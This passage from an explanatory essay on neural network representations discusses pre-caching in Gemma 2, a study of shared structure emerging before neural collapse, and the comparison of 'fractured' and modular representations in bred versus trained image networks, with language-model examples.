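The evidence that pre-caching is a form of planning is weak. Researchers searched Gemma 2 for features that mainly affected later predictions, and many of the ones they found related to code or other formal text. They also trained a linear map to predict tokens several steps ahead from one activation. The map relied less on these features than on features that affected the next token.

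### How unique contexts can teach shared structure

A passage of a few hundred words usually appears only once in the training text, followed by a single token. If two contexts never share a next token, it isn't obvious why a model should represent them as similar. The theory of neural collapse makes this even less obvious. It predicts that when a network trains for long enough on examples with one correct label each, and all labels are equally common, its last-layer activations will depend only on the label. The activations for any two labels should be equally far apart, however similar the labels' meanings.

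Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this with artificial languages. In the simplest language, an input such as "768 dark_red small_circle" has the label "red_circle". The number is different in each of the 800 inputs, so no context repeats. The loss does not count "red_circle" as any closer to "red_square" than to "blue_square". But early in training, the transformers placed inputs with the same color or shape closer together. After thousands more passes through the data, this structure faded and the labels moved toward being equally far apart. Larger models generally showed both phases more clearly. The early structure also appeared in a language with subjects, verbs and objects, and in one where the relevant word depended on nested brackets.

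The researchers reproduced the pattern in a much simpler network that only adds up the vectors of the input words. Every context is unique but shares words with others. "Dark_red" and "light_red" both occur with the labels for red circles, squares, triangles and stars, so the first updates push the two words' vectors in similar directions. The network has to learn more before it can treat each label separately.

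Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so they may never reach the late phase. This would fit the long-lasting features in Pythia, but the study doesn't establish it. The study trained its networks for up to 10,000 passes through small datasets, and they predicted only one token per input. Real training also includes many short contexts that repeat with different continuations. These could teach some of the shared structure in a more ordinary way, though the study leaves open how much.

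### The same output from a tangled network

All these explanations are inferences from a network's good predictions to what it must contain. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, warn against inferring too much. They compare two small networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color, so the picture shows everything the network can do.

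The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing ones they liked. The second had the same layered structure but was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture. In the bred network, the left-right symmetry of the skull appears early and later layers build on it. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

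Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured, because the network stores one regularity in several separate pieces, and entangled, because changing one thing also disturbs others that should be independent. The disorder remained when the researchers looked along principal components or changed weights in random directions, so a simple rotation of the activations doesn't seem to explain the difference. Hong proves that a model can predict the next token perfectly even when its hidden state contains information that changes without affecting the output.

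It is less clear how far the skull result applies to language models. The trained network had to fit only one picture, so a rule that also worked for other skulls would have helped it little. A language model is trained on millions of texts in which addition, grammar and sentiment recur, and a shared mechanism can improve its predictions on all of them. Kumar and colleagues consider this possibility and suggest testing it by training networks on many skulls. The bred networks also came from an unusual process in which people chose each step, often keeping symmetric images long before a skull appeared.

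Their evidence from language models is suggestive, as they say themselves. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the total wrong each time for chickens, ducks and geese. We would expect this if it had separate mechanisms for counting different things. GPT-4 didn't make the mistake, but that doesn't show it had a single mechanism, because a fractured network can also answer correctly wherever it has had enough training.

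Othello-GPT seems to update its board with many local rules, which fits the fractured picture. But Llama-3.1-8B uses the same circles to add numbers, months and hours, and a group of attention heads in the larger Llama model counts down in tweets, tables and haiku. Prediction can evidently produce both shared mechanisms and patchworks, so a low loss doesn't show which one a particular model has learned.
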